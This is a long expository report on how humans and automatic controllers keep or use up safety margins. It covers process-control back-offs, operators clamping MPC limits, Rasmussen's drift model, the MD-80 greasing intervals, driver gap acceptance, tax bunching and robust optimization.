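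| How the vessel runs | Average (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) | Time above 100 °C | Throughput |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 94 | 2 | 0.13% | 85 |
| Average set on the limit | 100 | 2 | 50% | 100 |
| Back-off for a 1% target | 95.35 | 2 | 1% | 88.4 |
| Same target, variation halved | 97.67 | 1 | 1% | 94.2 |
| Operator's own rate, variation halved | 97 | 1 | 0.13% | 92.5 |

Halving the variation at the 1 percent target gains almost 6 units of throughput. When the vessel exceeds the limit, the average excess also falls from 0.68 °C to 0.34 °C, so the plant is slightly safer measured against the stated limit.

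The comparison changes if there is an unnoticed steady error. Suppose the thermometer reads 2 °C low, so the vessel is always 2 °C hotter than anyone thinks. With a 1 percent target, the vessel would then exceed 100 °C about 9 percent of the time with the original variation and about 37 percent of the time with the variation halved. With the operator aiming for 94 °C, it would exceed 100 °C 2.3 percent of the time. Halving the variation made the smaller back-off possible but did not reduce the thermometer's error.

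### A measured example

In *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, Muske and Finegan compared this reasoning's predictions with the performance of a real distillation column. The column concentrates ethanol, and its product must be at least 74 percent ethanol by weight. The column recovers less of the ethanol when the product is purer, so the best average purity is just above 74 percent.

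The most common method of prediction assumes that the plant will violate the limit as often after the improvement as before. The average can then move by

(1 − new standard deviation / old standard deviation) × old distance to the limit.

For the vessel, this is (1 − 1/2) × 6 = 3 °C, which gives the last row of the table.

| Column operation | Average purity | Standard deviation | Time below 74% |
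| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual adjustment | 79.82% | 2.495 | 4.2% |
| Automatic control | 74.54% | 0.263 | 4.3% |

The formula predicted an average of 74.62 percent under automatic control, close to the 74.54 percent that Muske and Finegan measured. The column violated its 74 percent limit equally often under manual and automatic control, but its average distance from the limit fell from 5.82 points to 0.54 under automatic control. If the purity meter had read one point too high, the column's true average would have been below 74 percent under automatic control but still well above it under manual control.

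This was a short test on one column, with four hours of manual data and 90 minutes of automatic data. One of the original controllers was poorly tuned, so the improvement looks larger than it would have been over a well-run column. The 74 percent limit is for product quality, so nobody is injured when the product falls below it. Still, a plant's violation rate can stay the same after the plant has used up nine-tenths of its margin, because the rate doesn't measure the distance to the limit.

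The normal distribution is also an assumption. *Economic value of better control*, another article in Control, repeats a rule of thumb that each advance in control strategy halves the variation. It also warns that interactions and persistent disturbances can make the variation far from normal. Muske and Finegan's data from manual control had two peaks. A normal curve with the same average and standard deviation would put purity below the limit about 1 percent of the time, a quarter of the actual rate.

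Somebody also has to choose the acceptable rate of violation. Muske and Finegan note that earlier work suggested 5 percent for one of the methods without justifying the choice. Control Global's *Risky Business* argues that the rate should be set by weighing the cost of going over the limit against the economic gain from running near it. That would produce a wide margin where violations are expensive, if the calculation includes the full cost of an accident.

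### The cost of a back-off

*Design of plantwide control systems with focus on maximizing throughput* (Aske, 2009) gives the standard engineering account of how large a back-off should be. For a limit that the plant must never violate, as engineers usually treat limits on pressure and temperature, the back-off is the expected fluctuation plus the steady measurement error. For a limit on an average, such as some daily emission caps, only the measurement error counts, because high and low readings cancel out. The vessel calculation above covered only fluctuation, so an engineer who knew that the thermometer might read 2 °C low would add another 2 °C.

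The loss from a back-off is the shadow price multiplied by the size of the back-off. One more degree gives the vessel 2.5 more units of throughput, so a back-off of 4.65 °C reduces throughput by 11.6 units and one of 2.33 °C reduces it by 5.8. Aske stresses that a plant can never recover this loss. If its slowest unit runs below capacity for an hour, running that unit at capacity for the next hour does not make up the missing production. She therefore treats back-off as something to minimize, while accepting that better instruments and control also cost money. She cites a survey of more than 60 industrial experts, several of whom estimated that better control raises throughput by 5 to 10 percent.

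Physical delays limit how thin the margin can get. If a disturbance takes about an hour to have most of its effect and the controller's corrections take just as long to arrive, feedback does almost nothing to reduce the peak. In Aske's simulations of disturbances that rise and fall steadily, control significantly reduced the peak only when the delay was no more than about a quarter of the disturbance's time constant. An optimizer that accounts for fluctuation will therefore stay well short of some limits, however good its calculations are. Engineers can reduce that margin, for instance by moving the point where the controller adjusts the flow closer to the bottleneck.

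### What operators were allowing for

Fluctuation explains only part of the margin that operators keep. In the vessel example, 4.65 of the operator's 6 degrees would cover the fluctuation at a 1 percent target, leaving 1.35 degrees for everything else. Greg McMillan, an engineer with more than 50 years in industrial automation, reports in *How to Improve Setpoints in Industrial Processes* that, in his experience, other causes account for more of the margin than fluctuation does. He lists operators' favorite settings and their "war stories" about past trouble among these causes, and adds that operators naturally choose settings that minimize disruption, stress and extra work.

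The same list includes measurement error, deteriorating equipment and unknown changes in raw materials. A smoother temperature does not remove these hazards. McMillan recommends better instruments and better knowledge of the process, which would address some of them. But he also writes that sometimes an engineer "may just need to move the setpoint," and that doing so may earn a bonus. *Risky Business* advises engineers to correct the settings first, for easy profit, and to reduce the variation afterward. If someone moved the vessel to 97.67 °C without first halving its variation, its temperature would exceed the limit about 12 percent of the time. Whether that matters depends on what, if anything, the old setting was protecting against, and the operators may not have written that down.

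### Operators put margins back

Operators can resist the new position, because the controller runs to the limits in its tables and in most plants they can change those tables. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, describes being called to a refinery where an optimizer running a catalytic cracker and several distillation units had been off for quite a while. The operators had gradually tightened, or "clamped", most of the upper and lower limits on flows, temperatures and pressures. Nearly all the controllers under the optimizer were at a limit, so the optimizer could not improve anything. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

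Clamped limits preserve an informal margin, like the adjusted bounds on the refinery unit in the first section, but they can have side effects. Elnawawi and colleagues use a small example to show that clamping one more limit can move the best corner enough to make the controller reverse an adjustment, perhaps cutting the feed rate instead of raising it. An operator who wants a little more room on one temperature may cause an unwelcome change elsewhere.

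Operators probably clamp the controller partly because they can't see what it is doing. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analyzed the mental work of supervising one and found that the usual displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor the controller, diagnose problems or adjust it. They designed a more visual replacement. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues still described operators who turn the controller off whenever they do not understand it, sometimes for the rest of the shift. They also warned of the opposite response, in which operators hand all responsibility to the controller and blame it for every problem. Operators who do that are unlikely to keep a separate margin.

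It is unclear how common each response is. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, found few studies that systematically measured operators' difficulties, so they built a simulated plant that records every keystroke and mouse click to measure them. Boder, Forbes and McMillan write as people who install or sell control systems, and they mostly treat a switched-off controller as a failure.

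The advantage also fades without maintenance. *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, a university thesis, gives the typical life of such a control project as 18 to 48 months, while the process units last 20 to 30 years. Plants change and models go out of date, so a margin that a controller removes in its first week can return a few years later, when operators go back to running the unit by hand.

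### A tool that finds operators' margins

A refinery in Bratislava now uses software that looks for controller limits that operators have tightened. Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, developed it for a distillation column in the refinery's catalytic cracking unit, where a Honeywell controller handles 47 variables. They distinguish the "ideal" limit in the controller's technical documentation from the "real" limit that operators have currently set.

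They have a sensible reason for wanting to find the difference. Operators usually tighten a limit temporarily, to steady part of the plant during a disturbance, and should restore it afterward. If they forget, the tightened limit keeps restricting production, and with so many variables, nobody is likely to notice it on the screens.

The software rebuilds the controller's optimization problem for steady operation and solves it with the current limits. The solution includes a shadow price for every limit, and a limit with a shadow price of zero is costing nothing. For the others, the software compares the real limit with the ideal one and recommends keeping it if the two are the same or moving it back to the ideal if they differ. Engineers receive a list in order of shadow price.

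The study covers 48 hours of operation and works through one of them in detail. Of 58 limits, eight were saturated, meaning that the solution was pressed against them. Vargan and colleagues set one aside because the column was already beyond that soft limit. Of the other seven, four matched the documentation and three did not:

| Limit | Set by operators | Documented | Shadow price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
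| Variable 20, upper | 368.0 | 369.0 | 9,999 |
| Variable 8, upper | 316.0 | 326.0 | 9,999 |
| Variable 1, upper | 191.5 | 195.0 | 100 |

Vargan and colleagues report that the limits were tightened by 0.28 to 1.83 percent, although their figures for variable 8 come to about 3 percent. They also checked whether shadow prices, which strictly hold only for tiny changes, were accurate enough for changes of this size. They replaced each tightened limit with the documented one, solved the problem again and compared the results. The two methods agreed almost exactly for the first two limits and differed by 6.8 percent for the third, and they ranked the limits in the same order throughout the 48 hours. The shadow-price method, the faster of the two, takes about six seconds per operating point, so a refinery could run it all day.

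The software also plots the hourly loss from each tightened limit. The plot showed that an operator had tightened the limit on variable 20 for 12 hours and then restored it, as the procedure calls for. Vargan and colleagues thought the other two limits needed a closer look.

Before this software, a margin of a few units on a temperature or flow was easy to overlook. Now the software lists each margin with its price, its duration and a recommendation to remove it. The optimization problem counts operating costs, deviations from targets and penalties for breaking soft limits, but not the possibility that the documented limit is too high or that the operator tightened it because of a noise in a pump. The list would look the same whether the operator had forgotten to restore a limit or had a good reason for tightening it. Engineers still make the decision and can ask the operator, but anyone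 defending the margin now has to justify a known loss, and may have only a vague worry as a reason.

The recommendations stop at the documented limits, an important safeguard. The controller's designers put soft limits inside the hard ones as a buffer, and the software's recommendations leave that buffer in place. The three highest prices on the full list belonged to documented limits, which it recommended keeping. Prices for different variables are in different units, so their order is only a rough guide to what each limit costs. Even so, the list shows a manager which documented limits might be the most profitable to renegotiate.

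### Violations and accidents

The best evidence on safety would be a comparison of accident rates in similar plants with and without MPC, but nobody seems to have published one. Muske and Finegan's column suggests that violations need not increase in normal operation, but it is less clear what happens when something breaks.

*Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) draws on visits to more than five refineries and over a week of formal observation of operations. It describes controllers that push a plant into the furthest "corners" of the space of possible settings to keep it near peak profitability. When one of the optimizer's assumptions fails, conditions can deteriorate quickly because the plant was already near its limits. Operators then typically switch the controller off and take over a plant that is in trouble and has little safety margin left. The systems integrator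 in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* is enthusiastic about pushing a process against many limits at once, but according to the article's subheading, MPC is not designed for abnormal situations.

This matches the distinction between sharpness and tolerance, but the evidence is anecdotal, and Krebsbach and Musliner were promoting a different control system that they had helped develop. Their notes also describe errors and shortcuts by human operators. One operator typed "99" instead of "9", and a valve that should have barely moved opened almost completely. Operators also closed valves in two quick steps when the written procedure called for small steps over half an hour. An operator might keep a generous margin on the average temperature and then use it all up with one mistake.

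Plants have other protection beyond the operating limit. Perez (2016), in *Pushing Process Limits Without Compromising Safety*, lists the protections on a pressure vessel in order: an alarm, an automatic vent valve, a second alarm, an automatic shutdown and finally a relief valve, all set below the pressure at which the vessel would fail. A controller that runs at the operating limit still has these layers above it. They provide tolerance as long as their settings are right, but Perez warns that the settings may be wrong. They are scattered over many databases, and an operator would have to memorize thousands of numbers to know how much protection remains. Control systems are also easy to change, and gradual increases in capacity can bring a plant up to or past its original design limits. Perez works for a company that sells software for managing such limits, but the problem he describes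 does not depend on his product.

### Learned controllers

In model predictive control (MPC), engineers write the model and the limits. Controllers that learn by trial and error could in principle work without either, and plants have been slow to adopt them for that reason. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that standard versions of these methods do not guarantee that a controller will stay within limits, either while it is learning or afterward, and that this is a significant barrier to using them in plants where limits matter.

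Some methods take account of limits, but the survey points out that these mostly provide "statistical" safety, in which the controller respects a limit on average. Plants typically need it to respect the limit at every moment. Aske draws the same distinction between the two kinds of limit.

Learned controllers can also use back-offs. In the usual approach, described in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), engineers tighten each limit in the controller's model by enough that the real plant will stay within the original limit if the model stays within the tightened one. Some learned models estimate uncertainty as well as the most likely outcome, so the back-off can be larger where the model had less training data. If the uncertainty estimate is good, this margin would be better than one that operators keep out of habit.

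Researchers have also tried general-purpose language models in the supervisor's role. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 received summaries of a simulated plant's condition when an alarm went off and could intervene repeatedly as the situation developed. It kept the plant within all its hard limits in all 39 test runs. The plant's basic control loops alone did so in 24, and in the other 15 the plant shut itself down. This is encouraging evidence about recovery, the area in which Krebsbach and Musliner thought conventional controllers were weakest, but it does not show whether the model would do better than a trained operator. A run also counted as a success whether the plant stayed far inside its limits or only just within them, so the score does not measure how much margin was left. And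 the model's job was to rescue the plant, which gave it much less reason to use up a margin than an instruction to raise production would.

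## 1990s and 2000s: How people drift toward limits and where they stop

Control rooms make people look cautious, because operators leave room that automatic controllers then use. Accident researchers have described nearly the opposite, in which people use up safety margins themselves, a little at a time, without anyone deciding to. Rasmussen gave the best-known account of this in 1997. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries:

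- economic failure, beyond which the organization cannot afford to do the work this way
- unacceptable workload, beyond which people cannot or will not keep up
- functionally acceptable performance, beyond which people lose control of the hazard and may have an accident if they cannot step back

Management supplies a "cost gradient", a steady push away from economic failure and toward efficiency. Workers find an "effort gradient" themselves, away from heavy workloads and toward easier ways of doing the job. In Rasmussen's drawing, both lead toward the third boundary, that of acceptable performance. People discover these gradients by varying how they work from day to day as conditions change, which reminded him of the Brownian motion of gas molecules. For example, someone tries a shortcut that saves ten minutes, and nothing bad happens. Rasmussen thought the result would "very likely" be a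 systematic migration toward the third boundary.

Safety campaigns push the other way. Rasmussen drew them as a "counter gradient" that leads people to perceive a boundary some distance inside the real one, and he labeled the space between the two the error margin. If the real boundary is the true limit, the error margin is a margin to that limit, but it lasts only while the campaign continues. He expected the struggle for a good safety culture never to end, because the pressure of the work never stops.

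The model is a drawing without equations, but a simple calculation shows what it implies. Suppose a crew moves toward the perceived boundary by an average of 0.1 units a week, random variation adds or subtracts about 1 unit a week, and the crew turns back whenever it touches the boundary. A crew that starts 50 units away takes about 500 weeks to arrive. After that, its distance from the boundary averages 5 units, given by σ²/2μ, where σ is the random variation and μ is the steady push toward the boundary. Doubling the push halves both the travel time and the average distance. Halving the random variation doesn't change the travel time but cuts the average distance to 1.25 units.

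Layers of protection make the migration hard to notice, because when one worker disables a safeguard, the others still hold. How far one worker can safely go can also depend on which safeguards other people have already weakened. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in separate departments and companies had made decisions about the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable. Each was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see how all the decisions combined. A careful person in any one of those jobs could have kept a safety margin while colleagues' decisions moved the limit it was measured from.

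Rasmussen cites court reports on the Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl disasters as evidence for migration. An organization that drifts halfway to the limit and stops does not end up in a court report, so these cases show that drift can happen, but not how often it does or how often people stop in time.

### What satisficing leaves open

Rasmussen considered his migration model distinct from Simon's satisficing. He sorted theories of behavior into those that prescribe a norm, those that describe how people deviate from it, and those that describe what people actually do. He put satisficing in the second group, because it describes people as falling short of a rational ideal, and his model in the third.

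The two ideas are more compatible than this suggests. A person's aspiration level determines when they stop looking for more output, but they can still reach that level in many ways. Rasmussen argued that people choose among these ways through an adaptive search, guided by workload, cost, risk of failure and even the joy of exploration.

In the workshop from the linear programming example, a manager who is content to earn 20 might make ten batches of the second product. That uses all 10 units of staff time and leaves 5 of the 15 units of solvent allowance unused. Suppose the staff then look for the easiest way to earn the same 20. They shift toward the first product, which earns more per batch, until they make only that product and need 6.67 units of staff time. This exposes them to more solvent, so the unused allowance falls to 1.67 units. Two-thirds of the margin has gone, although nobody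 raised the target, because the staff satisficed on output but optimized on effort.

Rasmussen thought that people's performance would usually stay close to the point where they lose control. He pointed to findings that road users adapted to anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths in ways that offset the safety gain. He also observed that commercial success in a competitive environment implies working at the fringes of accepted practice. If so, firms that keep unusually wide safety margins may lose business to those that don't.

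### A drift with dates

The maintenance history of one aircraft type makes it possible to put a speed on drift. In 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80, crashed into the Pacific off California after a nut in its tail stopped gripping the screw that it moved along. The screw and nut set the angle of the horizontal tail, and without enough grease the nut's thread wears away. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, traces how the time between greasings grew:

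| Year | Flight hours between greasings |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

From 1985 to 1996 the interval doubled about every six years. The interval between checks for wear in the thread also grew. The manufacturer recommended a check every 3,600 flight hours, but by 1996 the airline was allowing about 9,550.

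Nobody broke a rule in extending the intervals. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines worked out the standards behind them, and each extension went only modestly beyond what had already worked. In this report's terms, people moved the stated limit and then complied with it. The last wear check on the accident aircraft, in 1997, found the thread exactly at the maximum permitted wear of 0.040 inches. Several days later, after a second, more favorable measurement, the airline returned the plane to service without replacing the parts.

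Dekker attributes the drift to an imbalance in feedback. The airline can immediately count the time and money that a longer interval saves, but it can't easily measure the safety it gives up. Each uneventful flight looks like proof that the last extension was safe. The technicians who measured the wear never had to record their results over time, so no one could see a trend.

The longer interval also made a missed greasing matter more. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous service, and may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. A single missed greasing would produce a gap that long on a 2,550-hour schedule, while mechanics on the original schedule would have had to miss about 15 in a row.

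This is still one case, reconstructed after a crash. Airlines extended many other maintenance intervals in the same decades, and some of those extensions were probably harmless.

### How long a new precaution lasts

Researchers can study drift in hospitals before an accident happens. In 2004 the chief anesthetist at a French military teaching hospital began requiring doctors to write down, the day before surgery, the planned drugs and the method of keeping the airway open. A different anesthetist might be on duty for the operation, so a written plan gave some protection against confusion. Two investigators on the staff monitored compliance without telling their colleagues, using the records of 717 patients from four periods over the year. Nobody issued reminders.

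Before the rule, doctors recorded an average of 62 percent of the required items. They recorded 78 percent just after its introduction and about the same six months later. By twelve months the rate had fallen sharply, and for the drugs that start anesthesia it had almost returned to its original level.

The doctors followed the precaution more often for the first operation of the day, usually the most complex, and less often for unscheduled surgery. By the end of the year they also followed it less for Monday operations, which a single anesthetist had to prepare on Sunday. After one anesthetist refused to come in on a Sunday to see a non-critical patient who had arrived late, a discussion convinced the staff that the rule was not absolutely necessary. This pattern fits Rasmussen's effort gradient, but it also shows people keeping a precaution where they sensed more danger. The investigators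 found no adverse event related to the rule, so the staff may have been right that it mattered little. The study covered only one ward with nine anesthetists.

Compliance is often low in medicine, even with rules that clearly matter. Vincent and Amalberti (2016), in *Safer Healthcare*, report that average compliance with hand-washing rules ranged from 16 to 81 percent in studies done before major campaigns. They describe much of health care, transport and industry as operating in an "illegal normal" zone, where people routinely break rules and no one is alarmed. Managers may tolerate or even encourage this because it helps meet productivity targets. Over time the violations can become more frequent and more serious, until any further lapse may easily harm a patient.

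Rule-breaking seems to happen at good hospitals too. In a survey described in *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, staff at two highly regarded children's hospitals reported similar levels of rule-breaking when giving medication, and more of it in emergencies. *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, distinguishes workers who habitually do whatever takes the least effort from workers who break a rule because the site lacks the equipment needed to follow it. More discipline might help with the habit but would do little about missing equipment.

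### How much room drivers leave

Driving provides some of the best measurements of the margins that people keep without a rule. Summala (2005), in *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts*, proposed that drivers keep several things within a comfortable range at once: safety margins, progress, compliance with rules, the behavior of the car and road, and enjoyment. He called this a satisficing model, and it resembles the version of Simon's theory in which a person has a separate aspiration for each goal. Because the safety margin is one of these goals, the driver keeps it on purpose. But a driver who is running late may give up some of it to bring progress back within its range.

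In *Quantifying drivers’ comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries*, Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015) measured the smallest gap at which drivers would turn left in front of an oncoming car. On a Swedish test track, 22 drivers chose whether to turn or wait for the car to pass. The car was a full-sized balloon that a computer drove at a constant 50 km/h. The experimenters adjusted the gap in steps to find each driver's minimum, then repeated the test after asking the drivers to behave as if they were very late for something important, such as a job interview.

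The margin was the time between the turning car leaving the crossing point and the balloon car reaching it. The median driver accepted 2.26 seconds when driving comfortably and 1.50 seconds when hurried. At 50 km/h, the balloon car would have been about 31 meters away for the comfortable turn and 21 meters away for the hurried one. All 20 drivers with usable data accepted a smaller margin when hurried. Earlier researchers had described margins of two seconds or less as safety-critical.

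Bärgman and colleagues concluded that drivers have two boundaries. They cross the first, the comfort boundary, only when they have a reason, such as being in a hurry. They will not willingly cross the second, the "dread" boundary, even in a hurry. Drivers therefore give up part of the informal margin as soon as someone applies pressure, without years of drift, but they keep another part. We can't tell from the study exactly how large that remaining part is on a real road, because drivers knew that they were facing a balloon and were only imagining the hurry. Everyone also did the hurried runs last, after plenty of practice.

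When hurried, drivers whose questionnaire answers suggested they were more rule-following unexpectedly accepted smaller gaps than the others did. Bärgman and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have been more willing to obey the instruction to hurry, and say that the result needs confirmation.

A stated limit can preserve a safety margin that people would otherwise use up. Comfort alone is a weak safeguard when conditions improve, because a better road or car lets a driver go faster while feeling just as safe. General speed limits stopped drivers from turning every such improvement into speed, and road deaths fell sharply after the limits took effect.

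### How tightly people cluster at tax thresholds

None of these studies directly measures sharpness, or how tightly people settle at a line, but tax economists have a measure that can. Many tax systems take a larger share of income above a threshold, which makes the threshold a natural place to stop. Economists count the taxpayers near it, estimate from the rest of the income distribution how many there would be without the change in rate, and call the surplus "bunching".

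Suppose people keep 80 percent of each extra dollar they earn below the tax threshold and 60 percent above it, and that they earn 0.25 percent more when the share they keep rises by 1 percent. Anyone who would have earned up to about 7.5 percent more than the threshold if the lower tax rate had continued above it will now earn exactly the threshold amount, because (0.8/0.6)^0.25 ≈ 1.075. If each 1 percent band above the threshold would have contained 1,000 taxpayers, about 7,500 should end up exactly at the threshold.

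Real taxpayers usually cluster much less than this. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), the economist Emmanuel Saez found clear bunching in American data at the first threshold of a tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found some at the income where people begin to owe income tax, and none at other thresholds. Self-employed people can adjust the income they report more easily than employees can, and Saez showed that tax evasion could explain the pattern. A reported figure may therefore sit at a limit when the true figure does not.

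Raj Chetty and colleagues (2011), in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, used Danish tax records to examine why employees bunch so little at tax thresholds. Finding a job with slightly different hours takes effort, so a small tax change isn't worth reacting to. As this explanation predicts, people responded disproportionately more where the tax rate jumped further. They also responded more at thresholds that affected many workers, because employers then offered jobs that paid about the threshold amount. An organization can thus bring people to a limit they would not have reached by themselves.

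Adjustment costs can protect a safety margin in the same way. In the workshop, each unit of unused safety allowance costs 1 a day in lost earnings. Suppose a new production plan costs 40 to introduce and stays in use for 20 days. Removing a margin of m units then gains 20m, which exceeds the cost only if m is more than 2, so smaller margins remain. If software cuts the cost of a new plan to 0.4, only margins below 0.02 units remain, even though nobody in the workshop has become less cautious.

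Earning slightly more than a tax threshold hurts nobody, so taxpayers have little reason to leave room for error. Tax data therefore show how tightly people cluster at a limit when the main obstacles are the difficulty of adjusting their income and a lack of control over it. Where adjustment is easy, as for the self-employed, people can also cluster tightly. A wide scatter below a safety limit is weak evidence that people are being careful, because the same obstacles could produce it.

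### Which margins would survive automation

Human safety margins have several sources, and software would not affect them all alike. Margins that come from imprecise control shrink as control improves, as with the heated vessel. Margins that come from limited search are probably the most likely to shrink, because software makes search easy. Some would remain where testing an alternative is slow or expensive, such as when it requires running a real plant differently for a week.

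People's tendency to save effort stops them from squeezing out the last bit of output, which leaves a margin, but it also makes them skip precautions. A program does not get tired, so it would tend to remove the margin and keep the precautions. It could write out an anesthesia plan for every patient as reliably on a Sunday as on a Tuesday, and log every measurement of thread wear. But computing and delay cost money, and a designer who rewards a program for finishing quickly or cheaply creates a new effort gradient.

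Fear is harder to replace. A driver's discomfort rises well before a collision, so it acts like the workshop's stoppage cost, which grew near the solvent cap and made even an optimizer stop short. Software has no such deterrent unless a designer adds one and decides how strong it should be. But fear responds only to dangers people can sense. Pilots couldn't feel the thread wearing away in the tail of the MD-80, nor could operators feel hydrogen cracking the steel at Anacortes. A program with the right instruments could be more cautious than people in such cases, provided it has a reason to be.

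Professional norms depend on other people. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* (2008), based on observations of and interviews with 23 consultant anesthetists, treats rule-breaking as partly social, and staff in the French hospital seem to have followed a senior colleague who stopped complying. Software would not stop complying because a colleague had, but it would also have no norm to begin with unless someone wrote one down or it learned one from examples of human work. A program that learned from that hospital's records would pick up a stronger norm from the first month after the rule was introduced than from the twelfth.

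## From 1999: What happens at the limit when the model is slightly wrong

The calculations so far assume that the heated vessel's stated limit of 100 °C is correct. Suppose instead that harm begins at 97 °C and nobody at the plant knows it. The operator and the two automatic controllers keep their previous settings.

| How the vessel runs | Average (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) | Time above 100 °C | Time above 97 °C |
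| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 94 | 2 | 0.13% | 7% |
| Controller with a back-off | 95.35 | 2 | 1% | 20% |
| Controller with half the variation | 97.67 | 1 | 1% | 75% |

The operator now exceeds the true limit for about an hour and a half a day, the less precise controller for 5 hours, and the more precise controller for about 18 hours. The plant's records would not show most of this. Both controllers exceed the stated limit for about 14 minutes a day, so they look equally safe.

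The margin to the stated limit has to cover both the fluctuation in temperature and any error in the limit itself. For a 1 percent target, the margin should be

2.326σ + b,

where σ is the standard deviation and b is how far the stated limit might be above the true one. Halving σ halves only the first term. As with the thermometer that read low, steadier heating does not reduce b. The engineers had left b out, which did less harm while the variation was large. Their original back-off of 4.65 °C kept the average temperature below 97 °C by luck. The smaller back-off of 2.33 °C did not.

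If the engineers had set b at 3 °C, the precise controller would run at 94.67 °C. It would exceed the true limit 1 percent of the time and produce 86.7 units, making it safer and more productive than the operator, who makes 85. With b at 2 °C, it would exceed the true limit about 9 percent of the time, slightly more than the operator does. The comparison between person and machine therefore depends heavily on b, which somebody has to estimate. If harm began at 90 °C, even the operator would be above the true limit 98 percent of the time.

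### Ninety published problems

The 3-degree error is invented, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested what small errors do to realistic optimization problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. They took 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library for testing optimization software. They found the best solution to each problem, changed the data slightly, and checked whether the solution stayed within the limits.

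They first had to decide which numbers might be wrong. They treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equation or was a simple fraction with a denominator of 100 or less. Most of the others were what they called "ugly reals", such as −8.598819. They assumed that nobody knows these numbers to more than three or four digits, because they usually describe a machine, a process or a forecast.

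Random changes of 0.01 percent made 13 of the 90 solutions violate some limit by more than 50 percent. In six of these, the violation was over 100 percent, according to a later account in *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009). The worst violation, 210,000 percent, occurred in a problem called PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints.

One constraint in PILOT4 shows how this can happen. It requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at least 23.4, and in the best solution the sum is exactly 23.4. That sum is a small difference between two large amounts. One term with an exact coefficient adds 104,958, and seven terms with uncertain coefficients subtract 104,935. An error of 0.1 percent in 104,935 is about 105, which is 4.5 times the required 23.4. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore report a worst-case violation of 450 percent for errors of that size.

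They also tried independent random errors of up to 0.1 percent, which are less likely to all go the wrong way. In 1,000 trials, the constraint failed half the time, and in 18 percent of trials it failed by more than 150 percent. The average violation was 125 percent. We should expect a binding constraint to fail half the time, since there is no slack and errors are equally likely in either direction. Smaller errors would make the violations smaller but no less frequent. The vessel behaved the same way when its average temperature was exactly at the limit.

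A reader could reasonably object that the large percentages don't measure harm, because they are relative to the number on the constraint's right-hand side, which can be small.

A shortfall of 105 in PILOT4 is only a tenth of a percent of the amounts involved, and whether it matters depends on what those amounts are. In 77 of the 90 problems, no violation exceeded 50 percent. The test fixes each plan before the errors appear, whereas a plant controller takes new measurements every minute and can correct for some of the errors. But the controller would correct toward the stated limit, so those corrections would not help if the limit were in the wrong place.

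Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then calculated solutions that would stay within the limits despite errors of 0.1 percent, ten times the size of the errors that had made the 13 fail. This protection worsened the objective by less than 1 percent in every problem. The fragile solutions were therefore only slightly better than safer ones nearby.

Protection can require a larger sacrifice in performance on paper. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, designed an antenna from 40 rings to minimize its sensitivity in unwanted directions. The best design had a sensitivity of 0.018 on paper. When they varied the rings' settings by up to 0.1 percent, it rose to between 97 and 536, which made the antenna useless. A protected design had a sensitivity of 0.065 on paper, more than three times as high, but stayed at that level under the same errors.

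### Optimizers that choose their own margin

The protected solutions came from an optimizer too. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski changed the problem so that keeping a margin became part of the best solution. Their method, *robust optimization*, begins with an *uncertainty set* U, which contains all the values of the data that the designer wants protection against. An ordinary linear program minimizes a cost cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b. Its *robust counterpart* is:

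- minimize t
- subject to cᵀx ≤ t and Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in U

The solution has the lowest guaranteed cost among plans that respect the limits for all the data in U. If each coefficient aⱼ in a limit can be off by up to δⱼ, independently of the others, the limit becomes

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

The second sum is the margin. It depends on the plan, so the optimizer can reduce it by choosing activities whose effects are better known.

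In the workshop from the linear programming example, the safety rule was 2x + y ≤ 15. If each product might cause up to 10 percent more solvent exposure than its listed figure, the rule becomes 2.2x + 1.1y ≤ 15, and the best plan moves from (5, 5) to about (3.64, 6.36). By the listed figures, this plan leaves 1.36 units of the safety allowance unused. That margin results from the 10 percent uncertainty, without anyone having specified it.

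This is cautious, because both products are unlikely to be at their worst together. A *chance constraint* instead requires the limit to hold with a chosen probability:

Prob(Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations σⱼ, this is the same as

Σ aⱼxⱼ + z√(Σ σⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b,

with z = 2.326 for a 1 percent chance of violation. The vessel's back-off is the simplest case of this formula.

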